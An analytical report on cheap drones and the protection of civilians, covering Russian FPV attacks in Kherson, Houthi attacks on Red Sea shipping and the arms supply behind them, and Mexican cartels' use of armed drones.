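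Some military writers think a live picture proves less than it seems to. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an FPV pilot under stress, watching a compressed two-dimensional image through goggles. The pilot may have only seconds between spotting a target and hitting it, and has no second person to confirm what it is. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* also warns that being able to see a target does not automatically make a crime more serious. This is a fair defence for a pilot who dives at a moving van after misidentifying it, but not for one who follows a car for several minutes, or who hovers over a couple lying wounded in a hayfield and drops another munition, as happened in Kharkiv region in October 2024.

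Soldiers on both sides have also made honest mistakes more likely. The monitors saw footage of people in uniform on the Ukrainian side using unmarked cars, and evidence that Russian soldiers had used civilian clothes and cars. Both practices are unlawful, and they give a pilot some reason to suspect an ordinary-looking vehicle. But the law requires a pilot who is in doubt to hold fire, and suspicion about unmarked cars cannot explain an attack on an ambulance with visible emblems.

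### The published videos

Hundreds of videos of Russian drones killing or injuring civilians have appeared on Telegram channels. The UN Commission concluded that the perpetrators, or people close to their units, ran the channels. Publishing the videos was itself a war crime, an outrage upon the victims' dignity, according to *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2025).

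The captions on the videos make it less certain that the norm had stopped restraining these units. Publishing the videos looks like strong evidence that it had, because people seldom publish what they are ashamed of. But a local official in Antonivka told the monitors that a drone had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street, while the channels that posted the video said it had killed a Ukrainian soldier. If the official was right, the caption was a lie, and whoever wrote it still thought the killing needed a false justification.

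Other posts offered no such excuse, declaring parts of Kherson region a "red zone" and announcing that "any movement of motor vehicles will be considered a legitimate target". These posts denied that civilians there had any protection, the kind of claim that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect to weaken a norm. The monitors could not establish who ran the channels or whether the posts reflected official Russian policy, so the evidence of open defiance is strong for the channels but weaker for the army.

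The posts also warned of further attacks and told people to leave, and every video showed the remaining residents what could happen to them. A unit could therefore publish its killings to frighten people, whether or not it was proud of them. Condemnation did not stop the practice. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) includes a still from Telegram footage of a Russian FPV attack on World Food Programme vehicles in October 2025, five months after the Commission's first report.

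The monitors had no Ukrainian footage from occupied territory for comparison because none had been made public. Ukrainian pilots may have carried out fewer such attacks, or had more reason to keep the footage private.

### Attacks in Russian-held territory

Ukrainian drones have also hit civilians. The monitors attributed 11 percent of short-range drone casualties up to April 2025 to attacks in occupied territory that killed 61 civilians and injured 282. Most of the victims lived in or near the cities of Horlivka and Donetsk. Drones struck cars and public buses that showed no sign of military use, and at least six attacks hit ambulances. One of these attacks killed a 58-year-old paramedic in Horlivka in January 2024.

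The Commission tried to investigate Russia's allegations about such attacks but could not reach a conclusion. It had no access to the territory and feared for the safety of witnesses, and Russia did not answer its questions. Russia thus obstructed an inquiry into crimes against people it claims as its own citizens. Russia's casualty figures are much higher than the UN's. Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed in occupied territory in October 2026, while UN monitors could verify 12 civilian deaths. With so little access, the difference may reflect Russian exaggeration, deaths the monitors missed, or both.

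The casualty data give little support to the idea that Russia's campaign led Ukraine to relax its own standards in return. The Horlivka ambulance attack came six months before the Kherson campaign began, so at least some of these violations cannot have been a response to it. UN investigators also verified fewer civilian casualties in occupied territory in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to UN News. But Russian authorities reported that casualties inside Russia rose by 121 percent. Both figures cover all weapons, and Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia could have caused much of the Russian increase.

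Casualty counts are a poor way to detect a change in standards. Monitors can barely observe the toll, so a Ukrainian commander could loosen the rules without any visible effect on it. Better evidence would come from training materials, written orders or pilots' testimony, ideally from before and after July 2024. If instructors who once taught pilots to break off an attack when in doubt had stopped teaching this, and cited Russian conduct as the reason, that would be an especially damaging form of reciprocity, because one army's violations would have changed what the other teaches.

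### Sudan and other wars

Small drones are killing civilians in other countries too. Greenwood, who maps cases from public sources, writes that deliberate attacks on civilians with small, cheap drones have become exponentially more common worldwide since early 2024. Such a map can include only attacks that someone filmed or reported, so part of the increase may be due to more filming.

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. An ICRC film lists Sudan, Ukraine, Gaza and Yemen among the places where people are arming drones. The Global Protection Cluster's *Civilian Protection in 2026* (2026) describes armed drones as a danger across the crises where its member agencies work, and places them alongside much older methods of war such as siege and sexual violence.

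In Kherson, drone pilots pick out individual civilians they can see, week after week. The killing of civilians by drones in Sudan does not show that this practice has spread there. A large drone that bombs a market may kill more people in a minute than a quadcopter does in a month, but such an attack is closer to an ordinary air strike, and many armies bombed markets before they had drones. The distinction matters for any argument about the effect of cheap drones, because the large drone may have cost millions of dollars.

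Large drones appear to cause many of the civilian drone deaths in Africa. ADF Magazine (2026), a US military publication, cites a report that counted more than 943 civilians killed in at least 50 incidents across six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024, an average of about 19 deaths per incident. Most short-range drone attacks in Ukraine kill one person or nobody, and one of the worst, on a bus carrying mine workers in Marhanets in April 2025, killed ten. Bombs and missiles dropped on crowds, as in the Ethiopian strike on the school compound in Dedebit, would be likely to produce an average as high as 19.

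To treat Sudan as a second case, researchers would need several years of casualty figures sorted by type of drone, and footage and testimony like those the Commission gathered in Ukraine. A high overall toll from drones would not be enough. For now, the evidence that cheap short-range drones have weakened the protection of civilians comes overwhelmingly from the war in Ukraine, and most of it concerns the conduct of one army.

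### The four tests

The right bank of the Dnipro provides the best evidence of how often Russian pilots break the rule against attacking civilians. Such attacks became routine there, whatever their share of all Russian drone flights. The monitors found that the frequency of the attacks, and the pilots' failure to call them off, were consistent with a policy of targeting any person or vehicle in certain areas. Casualties have also risen in other front-line regions, though perhaps only because there were more flights.

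The Russian government denies targeting civilians, while the Telegram channels advertise the attacks. The denial suggests that the government expects other governments to care. If the people running the channels belong to the units carrying out the attacks, as the Commission believes some do, then the soldiers' own standards have diverged from those their government professes.

The Commission accused the army of crimes against humanity, which is about as serious an accusation as such a body can make. But the attacks continued after the first report, and short-range drones hurt more civilians per month on average in early 2026 than in 2025. Prosecutors could build on the Commission's work on units and commanders, although they would still have to get the accused into court.

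Evidence that doctrine has changed is indirect. The Commission found that Russian forces were following an organisational policy, so commanders had evidently accepted drone attacks on civilians, even if Russian military manuals still forbid them.

The norm against attacking civilians therefore no longer restrains at least some of the Russian units along the river, but governments have not openly rejected it. Moscow lies about the attacks or blames Ukraine for them rather than claiming a right to kill civilians.

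### Attacks with costlier weapons

Russia killed many Ukrainian civilians before it had large numbers of short-range drones, and it still kills most of its civilian victims with other weapons. UN monitors verified 16,431 civilian deaths from the invasion to the end of June 2026, and short-range drones caused less than a tenth of them. In October 2026, missiles and long-range drones caused 55 percent of civilian casualties. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed 92 people that month, while short-range drones killed 68.

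The bombs can kill far more people in a single attack. On 2 November 2026, several hit a school in Komyshuvakha, including a shelter where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The monitors were still checking the identities of the dead but had confirmed that dozens were civilians. A month later, three days of air strikes on Kyiv killed 33 people, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *33 killed as Kyiv endures 3 days of intense Russian strikes* (2026).

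Not all of this counts against the argument from price. The UN's category of long-range weapons combines missiles with one-way attack drones, which are cheap for their range, so cheap drones also account for some of the 55 percent. The objection is still right on its main point, that the Russian army, which also bombs cities, disregarded civilians before it had $400 drones.

Short-range drones made it practical to target individual civilians. No army has enough missiles to use them this way. Artillery on the left bank could already reach Kherson, but a shell can't follow a car or wait for someone to come out of a house. Human Rights Watch published its own investigation of the Kherson attacks in 2025, in which the Russian pilots were using quadcopters that anyone can buy. Wille of Human Rights Watch told Swissinfo that civilians can now be targeted very precisely "for cheap".

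Accuracy and range mattered as much as price. Snipers terrorised the people of Sarajevo in the 1990s with bullets that cost far less than any drone, but they had to be within sight of the street. A short-range drone lets a pilot do something similar from up to 30 kilometres away, and is cheap enough for an army to use every day. Cheap drones gave Russian commanders who were already willing to harm civilians a way to make ordinary life impossible along a whole riverbank, which missiles and shells had not done in the two years before. The drones probably did not make commanders more willing to harm civilians.

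### Proposals for changing how drones are used

*Deadly Drones* recommends that pilots be properly trained in humanitarian law, verify each target, and break off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian. Training could prevent mistakes by stressed pilots who take every man for a soldier, but it would do little about pilots whose commanders want the civilians gone.

The monitors also proposed that armies review their short-range drone attacks and revise their tactical guidance accordingly. This may be their most useful recommendation, because the drone's camera has already recorded the evidence. A drone commander can review a sample of recordings every week, while an artillery commander has to send someone to find out whom a shell hit. Any army that cares about the law could start at once, and an army that refused would find it hard to claim it didn't know whom its drones were hitting.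 The same recordings could support the prosecutions the monitors want, of commanders as well as pilots. The monitors also asked armies to keep soldiers out of populated areas and out of civilian clothes and cars, which would leave pilots with fewer excuses for hitting civilians.

The ICRC also works from the existing law. Its *Eyes in the sky, weapons in hand* (November 2026) discusses FPV drones in particular as a growing challenge for compliance and for the protection of civilians. This approach is fast because nobody has to negotiate a treaty before demanding that pilots spare ambulances. It can also settle honest disagreements about what a pilot must check, and help armies that want to comply write better orders. In Kherson, though, the rules were already clear. Existing law is harder to apply to drones that pick their own targets, because it assumes that a person makes the decision.

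A ceasefire can protect civilians without changing anyone's attitude to the law. In October 2026 a temporary local ceasefire took effect around Oleshky, a town on the left bank opposite Kherson. While it lasted, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, although mines continued to hurt people. Six civilians died and 105 were injured in the region that month, fewer than in previous months, and the monitors think the ceasefire may have contributed. One short truce is weak evidence, but if the ceasefire caused the lull, pilots stopped attacking when their commanders told them to, which fits the Commission's finding that the attacks were under central control.

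Drones also make ceasefires harder to write and to police. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava 2026), published by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes these difficulties and offers options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. One difficulty is that an agreement to stop shooting leaves unclear whether an unarmed drone may still fly over the other side's trenches. Soldiers below cannot easily tell whether it carries a camera or a grenade, so they may shoot it down, and each side will then accuse the other of breaking the truce. A ban on all drone flights within a fixed distance of the line would be easier to enforce than a ban on armed flights alone, but armies that rely on drones to warn them of an attack would be reluctant to accept it.

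Somebody would also have to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Enabling Peace* (2026) estimates that the front could be more than 1,000 kilometres long, and recommends combining several technologies on land, at sea and in the air. Such equipment could reduce the number of human monitors and give them a more accurate record of events. Tracing a short-range drone to its pilot would still be difficult, because the drone can take off from a back yard 30 kilometres away and destroy itself on impact. Negotiators could make violations easier to trace by requiring both armies to keep their flight recordings and hand them over when a civilian is hurt.

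## Houthi attacks on merchant ships

The Houthis have repeatedly announced which merchant ships they intend to attack, whereas Russia denies attacking civilians. The Houthi attacks in the Red Sea challenge the norm that armed forces leave alone neutral merchant ships, those of countries that are not fighting. Under the law of naval warfare, such a ship loses its protection only in narrow circumstances, such as when it tries to run a blockade and refuses to stop when warned. It does not become a lawful target because its owner also does business with one side.

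Navies broke this rule long before drones existed. German submarines sank neutral ships without warning in both world wars. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but did not increase his sentence because British and American submarines had also sunk ships without warning. In the "tanker war" of the 1980s, Iraq attacked ships serving Iranian ports, and Iran attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were helping Iraq. Together they hit several hundred merchant ships, using aircraft, missiles, mines and speedboats. The UN Security Council condemned attacks on ships bound for Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1984, and the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. The attacks stopped when the war ended in 1988, and governments continued to treat neutral shipping as protected.

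### From the Gaza campaign to the Saudi embargo

The Washington Institute has mapped Houthi attacks on ships dating back to 2019, but the sustained campaign began on 19 November 2023, when Houthi fighters seized the car carrier Galaxy Leader. The Houthis said they were acting in solidarity with Palestinians in Gaza and would target ships linked to Israel. They later added ships linked to the United States and Britain, according to AFP's *Houthi’s most dangerous Red Sea attacks on commercial ships*. In practice they hit ships connected to more than a dozen countries, as *Houthi attacks on commercial vessels* records.

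By July 2025 the Houthis had targeted more than 100 merchant ships, sunk four, seized one and killed at least eight sailors, according to Reuters' *Notable Houthi Attacks on Merchant Ships in the Red Sea* (2025). Two of the four sank in one week that month, after a seven-month pause. In September the Houthis claimed to have hit the tanker Scarlet Ray with a missile, days after Israel killed their prime minister (AFP's *Yemen's Huthis say they targeted Red Sea ship with missile* (2025)). In November they announced that the campaign was over, citing the ceasefire in Gaza.

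The National (2026) reported that the Houthis took at least a month to join the war between Iran and the United States, which began on 28 February 2026, and largely held back after the April truce. UKMTO, the British naval office that collects reports from merchant ships, lists only three attacks on Red Sea shipping in the year to 7 August, compared with 74 incidents related to the Iran war (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026).

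On 20 July the Houthis declared a maritime embargo on Saudi Arabia in response to what they called a Saudi siege of Yemen, which Riyadh denies. They then claimed a ballistic missile attack on a Saudi ship for defying the embargo, according to Al Bawaba's *Houthis claim ballistic missile strike on Saudi ship in Red Sea* (2026). On 11 August an unknown projectile hit the Tihamah, a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship, and killed four of its crew. Yemen's government blamed the Houthis, who did not claim the attack, according to MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Four Killed as Houthis Attack Egyptian Ship Supporting Yemen’s Government* reports that the ship had links to Yemen's government, so its neutrality is debatable.

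In September the Houthis took Perim, an island in the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. On 20 November they told shipping companies to move their vessels out of Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports. They threatened to attack those ports if the Saudi-led coalition struck Hodeidah, the main port under Houthi control. Ten days later they claimed to have struck Jeddah. The Saudi government had not confirmed any damage, according to The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026).

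Far more ships have changed course than have been hit. About 25,000 merchant ships a year used the Red Sea before the campaign and about 10,000 in early 2025, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). Most of the ships that stopped using the route went around southern Africa, a much longer voyage. The White House gave these figures while justifying air strikes, but nobody disputes that traffic fell steeply.

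Some of the traffic came back. The Maritime Executive's *Rising Tensions in Yemen Threaten Red Sea Transits* (2026) shows heavy traffic on the approach to the strait on 25 June 2026. The Houthis' Saudi embargo reversed the recovery within days, and Rahman's *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* (2026) reports that traffic through the strait had dropped 56 percent by late July. In early November an average of 28 ships a day passed through, according to *Update 112 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) from the Joint Maritime Information Center, which a Western naval coalition publishes. At that rate about 10,000 ships would pass in a year, roughly the White House's figure for early 2025.

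### What drones did and what missiles and boats did

The table lists the seizure, the four sinkings and two of the other deadly attacks. The details come mainly from Reuters, gCaptain, JURIST's *UN Security Council extends Yemen ceasefire mission amid rising Red Sea hostility* (2025) and India Seatrade News.

| Ship | Date | Weapon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Leader | November 2023 | Fighters landed by helicopter | Seized |
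| Rubymar | February 2024 | Ballistic missile | Sank |
| True Confidence | March 2024 | Ballistic missile | Three killed |
| Tutor | June 2024 | Uncrewed boat | Sank, one killed |
| Magic Seas | July 2025 | Speedboats, missiles, uncrewed boats and drones | Sank |
| Eternity C | July 2025 | Drones and missiles, over two days | Sank, at least four killed |
| Tihamah | August 2026 | Unknown projectile | Four killed |

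None of the four ships sank because of aerial drones alone. A one-way attack drone carries a fairly small warhead and usually hits a ship above the water, where it can start a fire or kill someone on the bridge. An uncrewed boat explodes at the waterline and lets water into the hull. It may also be cheap, since a fishing skiff with explosives and a remote control is enough. A militia cannot improvise an anti-ship ballistic missile from hobby parts, because the missile has to home in on a moving ship after a flight of perhaps hundreds of kilometres.

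Drones let the Houthis attack often, wear down crews and force warships to use up ammunition. After the attack on the Tihamah, a drone injured three coastguards who were trying to rescue the crew, according to Yemeni military sources cited by MarineLink. But a group with only cheap aerial drones would probably have sunk far fewer ships, or none. The deadliest part of the campaign relied on missiles, which the Houthis owe mostly to Iran.

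### A $35,000 drone against a $2 million interceptor

The Houthis' long-range drones follow Iranian designs, so the price of a Shahed is a reasonable guide to theirs. An anonymous *Actor Brief* on the Houthis (2026) gives a price of $20,000 to $50,000, which is the usual range for the Shahed and quite possibly copied from Shahed estimates. The midpoint is $35,000, the figure CSIS used for Russia's drones. The brief puts the missiles that shoot down Houthi drones at several million dollars each. Press reports usually give a price of about $2 million for the SM-2, a standard interceptor on US destroyers.

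At those prices, each interceptor costs the same as 57 drones. The ratio is 100 at the low drone price and 40 at the high one. Crews often fire two missiles at one target to be safe, which doubles the ratio.

An interceptor's price should be compared with the value of what the drone would have hit, not with the drone's price, which makes the exchange look ruinous for the defender. One tanker that left the Red Sea in July 2026 was carrying 2 million barrels of crude, according to MarineLink's *Red Sea Shipping Slows After Houthi Attack on Saudi Arabia* (2026). Even at $50 a barrel, the cargo would be worth $100 million, the price of fifty interceptors, not counting the ship or the people on board. Shooting down a drone that would have missed wastes an interceptor, but the captain seldom knows which drones will miss.

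The ratio also leaves out how much each side can spend, and the United States can outspend the Houthis by far more than 57 to one. Its supply of interceptors is a tighter limit than money, because factories make them slowly and a destroyer normally has to go into port to reload its launch cells. A navy can also shoot down drones with deck guns or from helicopters, for a small fraction of the price of an interceptor. The Houthis need imported engines and electronics, and air strikes can destroy launch sites and workshops that cost more than the drones.

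The American campaign of March to May 2025 shows how little the ratio can predict. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, judges that the Houthis arguably fought the United States to a standstill. Two of the American losses it lists had little to do with cheap drones. The Navy lost two F-18 fighters when ships manoeuvred to avoid Houthi fire. Over a longer period, the Houthis also shot down as many as 25 Reaper drones, worth more than $750 million in total, with the 358, an Iranian surface-to-air missile that costs less than a Reaper. The two sides agreed a truce in May without publishing the terms, and two months later the Houthis sank two ships that were not American.

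By 2026 the Houthis hardly needed to attack merchant ships, because threats alone kept many away. A threat costs less than even the cheapest drone, and navies cannot intercept it. Traffic fell by more than half in the week after the Houthis declared the Saudi embargo, although UKMTO counted only three attacks in the Red Sea in more than seven months. Shipowners and insurers remembered the hundred earlier attacks.

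### How supplies got past the embargo

The Security Council imposed an arms embargo in April 2015 on named leaders in Yemen, including Houthis, and on those acting for them. It extended the embargo to the Houthis as a group in February 2022. The UN inspects large ships bound for Houthi ports, and foreign navies stop suspicious vessels at sea. The United States and its partners intercepted at least 20 Iranian smuggling vessels between 2015 and 2024, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Seized at Sea* (2024).

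The Century Foundation's researchers interviewed about 150 people and built a database of almost 140 seizures. They describe four supply channels:

- dhows, the region's traditional cargo boats, which bring weapons and parts from Iran and hand them to smaller boats off Yemen
- traders in Djibouti and Somalia who buy or receive goods and send them across to Yemen
- container ships, mostly carrying Chinese goods, which bring drone parts among ordinary imports
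- lorries from Oman and the United Arab Emirates

The organisers use another route when the authorities close one. In 2023 Saudi Arabia allowed container ships back into the Houthis' ports as part of its effort to leave the war, and the Houthis also used this route to ship military goods. Between October 2023 and May 2024, at least five large cargo ships sailed straight from Iran to Houthi ports without stopping for the UN inspection.

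Much of the military equipment shipped to the Houthis does not look like a weapon. In November 2024 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces arms in war zones, examined cargo from a ship that had been carrying fertiliser to the Houthi port of Salif. The organisation's paper *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) lists hundreds of commercial drones, small jet engines, and gas cylinders labelled "oxygen" that were for hydrogen fuel cells, which could let a drone fly much further. Customs officers who spot such a cargo may still have to let it go. The Century Foundation describes "rescue teams" of well-connected tribesmen who negotiate the release of smugglers, and lawyers who have sued Yemen's government to recover containers of drone parts and rocket fuel ingredients.

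Seizures also miss some of the most important items. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but navies have seized only five motors for them, all in one shipment in January 2024. Either the motors come by an undiscovered route, or the Houthis make more of them than outsiders think.

### Iranian kits or Yemeni factories

Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, published in May 2026, examined more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea. Many came from a dhow captured in June 2025 with some 750 tonnes of cargo. The parts belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missiles, and carried codes showing which system they belonged to. The codes used the missiles' Iranian names rather than their Houthi ones. One of the organisation's researchers called the shipments "DIY kits". According to The Jerusalem Post, the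 organisation concluded that the Houthis still rely on outside supply and have limited capacity to make advanced missiles and drones.

The Century Foundation emphasises local manufacture. In its database, components and raw materials made up about 35 percent of seizures by 2020, and more than 80 percent of seized items in 2024 and 2025. From 2021 to 2025, 35 percent of the items originated in China and 21 percent in Iran. In 2025 officials in Aden seized containers with computer-controlled lathes, welding robots and equipment for making circuit boards, none of which is needed just to assemble a kit.

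The Century Foundation and Conflict Armament Research disagree less than they seem to. Both examined the June 2025 dhow, and both find that the Houthis' advanced missiles are Iranian designs that need Iranian parts. The Century Foundation says the Houthis make missile bodies, fuel and explosives themselves but depend on Iran for guidance systems and motors. Conflict Armament Research could link only 5 percent of the components to Iranian production, but this doesn't contradict its finding, because Iran itself buys electronics abroad, as it does for the drones it supplies to Russia.

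The sources conflict over how to interpret shipments of parts. The Century Foundation counts components as material for manufacturing, so a rising share of components suggests a growing arms industry. But Iran can also take finished missiles apart to make them easier to hide. If it started doing this more often, the share of components would rise even if Yemeni workshops made nothing new. The labelled kits suggest that disassembly explains part of the increase, though it can't explain the shipments of lathes.

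Conflict Armament Research and the Century Foundation also seem to differ about drones. The first mentions limits on the Houthis' ability to make advanced drones as well as missiles, while the second thinks they can build a significant proportion of some weapons from imported parts. The Iran Primer's *Houthi Explainer* likewise describes the Houthis making drones locally from Iranian components and commercial parts. The best way to reconcile the two views is to consider how complex each weapon is. An analyst quoted by Iran International said that the more complex a projectile is, the more likely the Houthis are to need Iran for the whole system or its parts. A Yemeni workshop can build a simple propeller drone with an imported engine, but not a cruise missile's radar seeker.

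The Iran war was an imperfect test of this dependence. In spring 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port that had handled much of the Houthis' supply. According to the Stimson Center, a vessel from there that Yemeni forces intercepted on 27 March carried copper wire and medicines, but no known missile parts. Yet the Houthis were still claiming missile attacks in July. They may have been using up their stocks, in which case their missile fire should dwindle if the port stays under pressure. If their fire doesn't dwindle, the Century Foundation's account will look stronger.

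The embargo has a better chance of stopping missiles, which caused most of the deaths at sea, than of stopping cheap drones. Inspectors looking for missile motors and seekers have to find a small number of items that only a few states can supply. To stop drone engines and fibreglass, they would have to search a large part of the region's ordinary trade.

### Whether the norm has eroded

The Houthis have attacked merchant ships often, but in bursts that followed regional politics. They targeted more than 100 ships in under two years, stopped for months at a time, and attacked few in early 2026. Even in 2024 and 2025, they attacked well under 1 percent of passing ships, assuming traffic never fell below the White House's figure of 10,000 ships a year. They stopped during truces and resumed when they had a cause to fight for, and drone supplies do not explain the pauses.

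The Houthis defend the attacks openly, publishing footage and having their military spokesman announce strikes on television, which counts against the norm. But they have not claimed a right to sink any ship they like. They say each target has a link to an enemy, and in November 2026 they were still stating that ships with no Saudi connection could pass safely. Their silence about the Tihamah may mean that they considered the deaths of four sailors shameful, or only that someone else fired.

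This is a dispute over how to apply the norm, but the Houthis keep adding to the list of ships they claim the right to attack. The list began with Israeli ships, then grew to include ships with Israeli links, and later American, British and Saudi ones. The Houthis' Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center also offers shipowners a free "safe transit" service for vessels outside the ban, although the Joint Maritime Information Center could not confirm that anyone has used it. A captain who asks the Houthis for permission concedes that passage depends on it. If shipping companies came to accept this as normal, that would be stronger evidence that the norm is eroding than another sinking would be.

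Other governments have mostly condemned the attacks. On 10 January 2024 the Security Council adopted resolution 2722, which demanded that the Houthis stop and noted the right of states to defend their ships (Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)). The Council has since repeatedly renewed a requirement for monthly reports on the attacks. The July 2025 renewal passed by 12 votes to none, with Algeria, China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2787 (2025), Security Council Extends Reporting Requirement on Houthi Attacks* (2025). A year later the vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Secretary-General’s Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea* (2026)). Abstentions fell only because Algeria had left the Council. China and Russia often side against Washington, but neither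 used its vote to defend the attacks. Pakistan, which supported the 2025 text, condemned attacks on all commercial shipping, with no exception for ships linked to Israel (Associated Press of Pakistan (2025)).

Monthly reports do not stop attacks, and punishing the Houthis has been expensive and inconclusive. American, British and Israeli forces bombed the group, the European Union sent warships to protect merchant vessels, and the United States designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation. None of this permanently restored traffic to its old level. These responses suggest that governments still believe in the norm, but they have failed to enforce it, and shipowners have responded by sending their ships around Africa.

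The United States has also attacked a merchant ship, but it defended the attack in terms of the old rules. It has been blockading Iran, and on 7 November 2026 one of its aircraft disabled a bulk carrier, the Huda, in the Gulf of Oman. By the US account, the crew had ignored repeated warnings, and the aircraft fired at the stern after telling the crew to leave that part of the ship. Whether or not the blockade is lawful, Washington claimed the exception for ships that run a blockade, rather than claiming that merchant ships in general had become targets.

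The strongest recent evidence that the norm is weakening comes from the Strait of Hormuz. On 23 September 2026 a projectile struck the bulk carrier Cape Dao there and killed one person, two days after a drone hit a tanker in the same strait (Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026)). The center attributed a continuing pattern of attacks and harassment to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and listed more attacks in November. If neutral shipping has lost protection in two straits at once, the norm has weakened more than the Red Sea attacks alone would suggest. But falling drone prices are hard to blame for Iran's conduct, because Iran was already attacking neutral tankers in the Gulf in the 1980s.

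## Armed drones in the hands of Mexican cartels

Unlike the Houthis, who publish rules about which ships they will attack, Mexican drug cartels never accepted the laws of war in any form, so cheap drones cannot have weakened their respect for those laws. The cartels killed civilians on purpose long before they had armed drones. In 2008 attackers threw grenades into crowds celebrating Independence Day in Morelia, the capital of Michoacán state, and killed eight people. Three years later gunmen set fire to a casino in northern Mexico and killed 52, according to ABC News' *Why Mexican cartels are increasingly using car bombs and other explosives* (2026).

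Small drones have ended the Mexican government's monopoly of air power, but that monopoly depended on who owned aircraft, not on a norm of restraint. *WEBINAR RECAP* (2026), from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes the criminal justice researcher Suat Cubukcu as saying that states' hegemony in the air had "pretty much evaporated" where small drones are concerned. Cubukcu is right, but this doesn't show that gangs abandoned a norm, because a gang that had no means of bombing a village from the air could not have been choosing to hold back.

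Cartels do visibly practise one restraint that they could lose, which is that they avoid attacking Americans on American soil.

### Three counts of drone attacks

Mexico's defence ministry has published the largest count of drone attacks. According to the Mexican newspaper El Economista (2023), it recorded 605 by August 2023: five in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first months of 2023.

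*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, Small Wars Journal, 2026) counted 221 attacks by cartels and other criminal groups over five years. The NCITE researchers used public sources, mainly ACLED's data. Only 27 of the attacks killed anyone. They killed 77 people in total, and the casino fire alone killed two-thirds as many.

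Håvard Haugstvedt of the University of Stavanger found just 44 documented cartel drone incidents between 2017 and 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) attributes 18 of them to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG), one of Mexico's most powerful criminal organisations, and 14 to La Familia Michoacana.

The gap between these totals remains when they are converted to monthly rates. The ministry counted about 19 attacks a month from January 2021 to August 2023, while NCITE's five-year average is under four. The ministry can presumably draw on reports from soldiers in remote districts, whereas NCITE relies on published accounts. The ministry and NCITE may also be counting different things. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) reports the ministry's 260 incidents as part of an announcement about explosive devices,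 so some may be single bombs from the same raid. Labels also complicate counting because, as Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* points out, reports usually use "improvised explosive device" for both drone-dropped bombs and bombs buried in roads. Haugstvedt's total is so small that it probably reflects a stricter standard for what counts as a documented case.

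All three totals are probably too low. Residents of parts of Michoacán told reporters in 2023 that drone bombings happened almost daily. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* reports that ACLED has recorded only about 670 armed-drone events in all of Latin America since 2018. The Mexican ministry had counted nearly that many in Mexico alone by August 2023.

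The ministry's figures best show how quickly drone attacks increased, and NCITE's best show how rarely they kill. Neither set is much use for ranking the cartels. NCITE could not attribute 136 of the 221 attacks it counted to any named group, so CJNG's 19 percent share is a minimum.

### Villagers, rivals and police

Cartels most often send armed drones against civilians, village self-defence forces and rival gangs, according to NCITE's report. They attack police and soldiers less often, though such attacks seem to be increasing. This choice of targets is unusual, since Haugstvedt (2024) found that most drone attacks by armed groups around the world hit military and other hard targets. Public sources probably exaggerate the civilian share of cartel attacks, because priests report bombed villages while gangs don't report their own dead. But the same bias affects the data on other armed groups,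 so the difference between cartels and those groups is more reliable than the estimate of the civilian share.

In 2023 attackers used drones to drop homemade bombs on El Caracol, a village in the mountains of Guerrero state, at least six times. They also fired heavy guns. The attacks killed two men and drove about 600 people out for several days. Most of the houses had sheet-metal roofs, so those who stayed crowded into the few concrete rooms. El Economista reported that local media linked the attacks to a fight over territory between La Familia Michoacana and a gang called Los Tlacos.

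CJNG has done the same in Michoacán on a larger scale. Its enemy there, an alliance called Cárteles Unidos, has roots in the local villages. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* reports that CJNG bombed rural areas to make them unusable and drove out tens of thousands of people instead of trying to win their obedience. A few drone pilots can empty a hostile village, while holding it requires gunmen who stay there.

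Doctor and Walsh argued in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (2021) that drones do not let militants engage regularly in strategic coercion, and that militants would use them mainly for tactical purposes. Haugstvedt thinks cartels do coerce with drones, and reads the attacks on farming communities as deliberate messages about who controls the territory. Both views can be right, because a government is much harder to coerce than a village with tin roofs and no soldiers. Drones are also rarely the only weapon involved. The attackers in El Caracol had guns too, so nobody can say how many families would have left without the drones.

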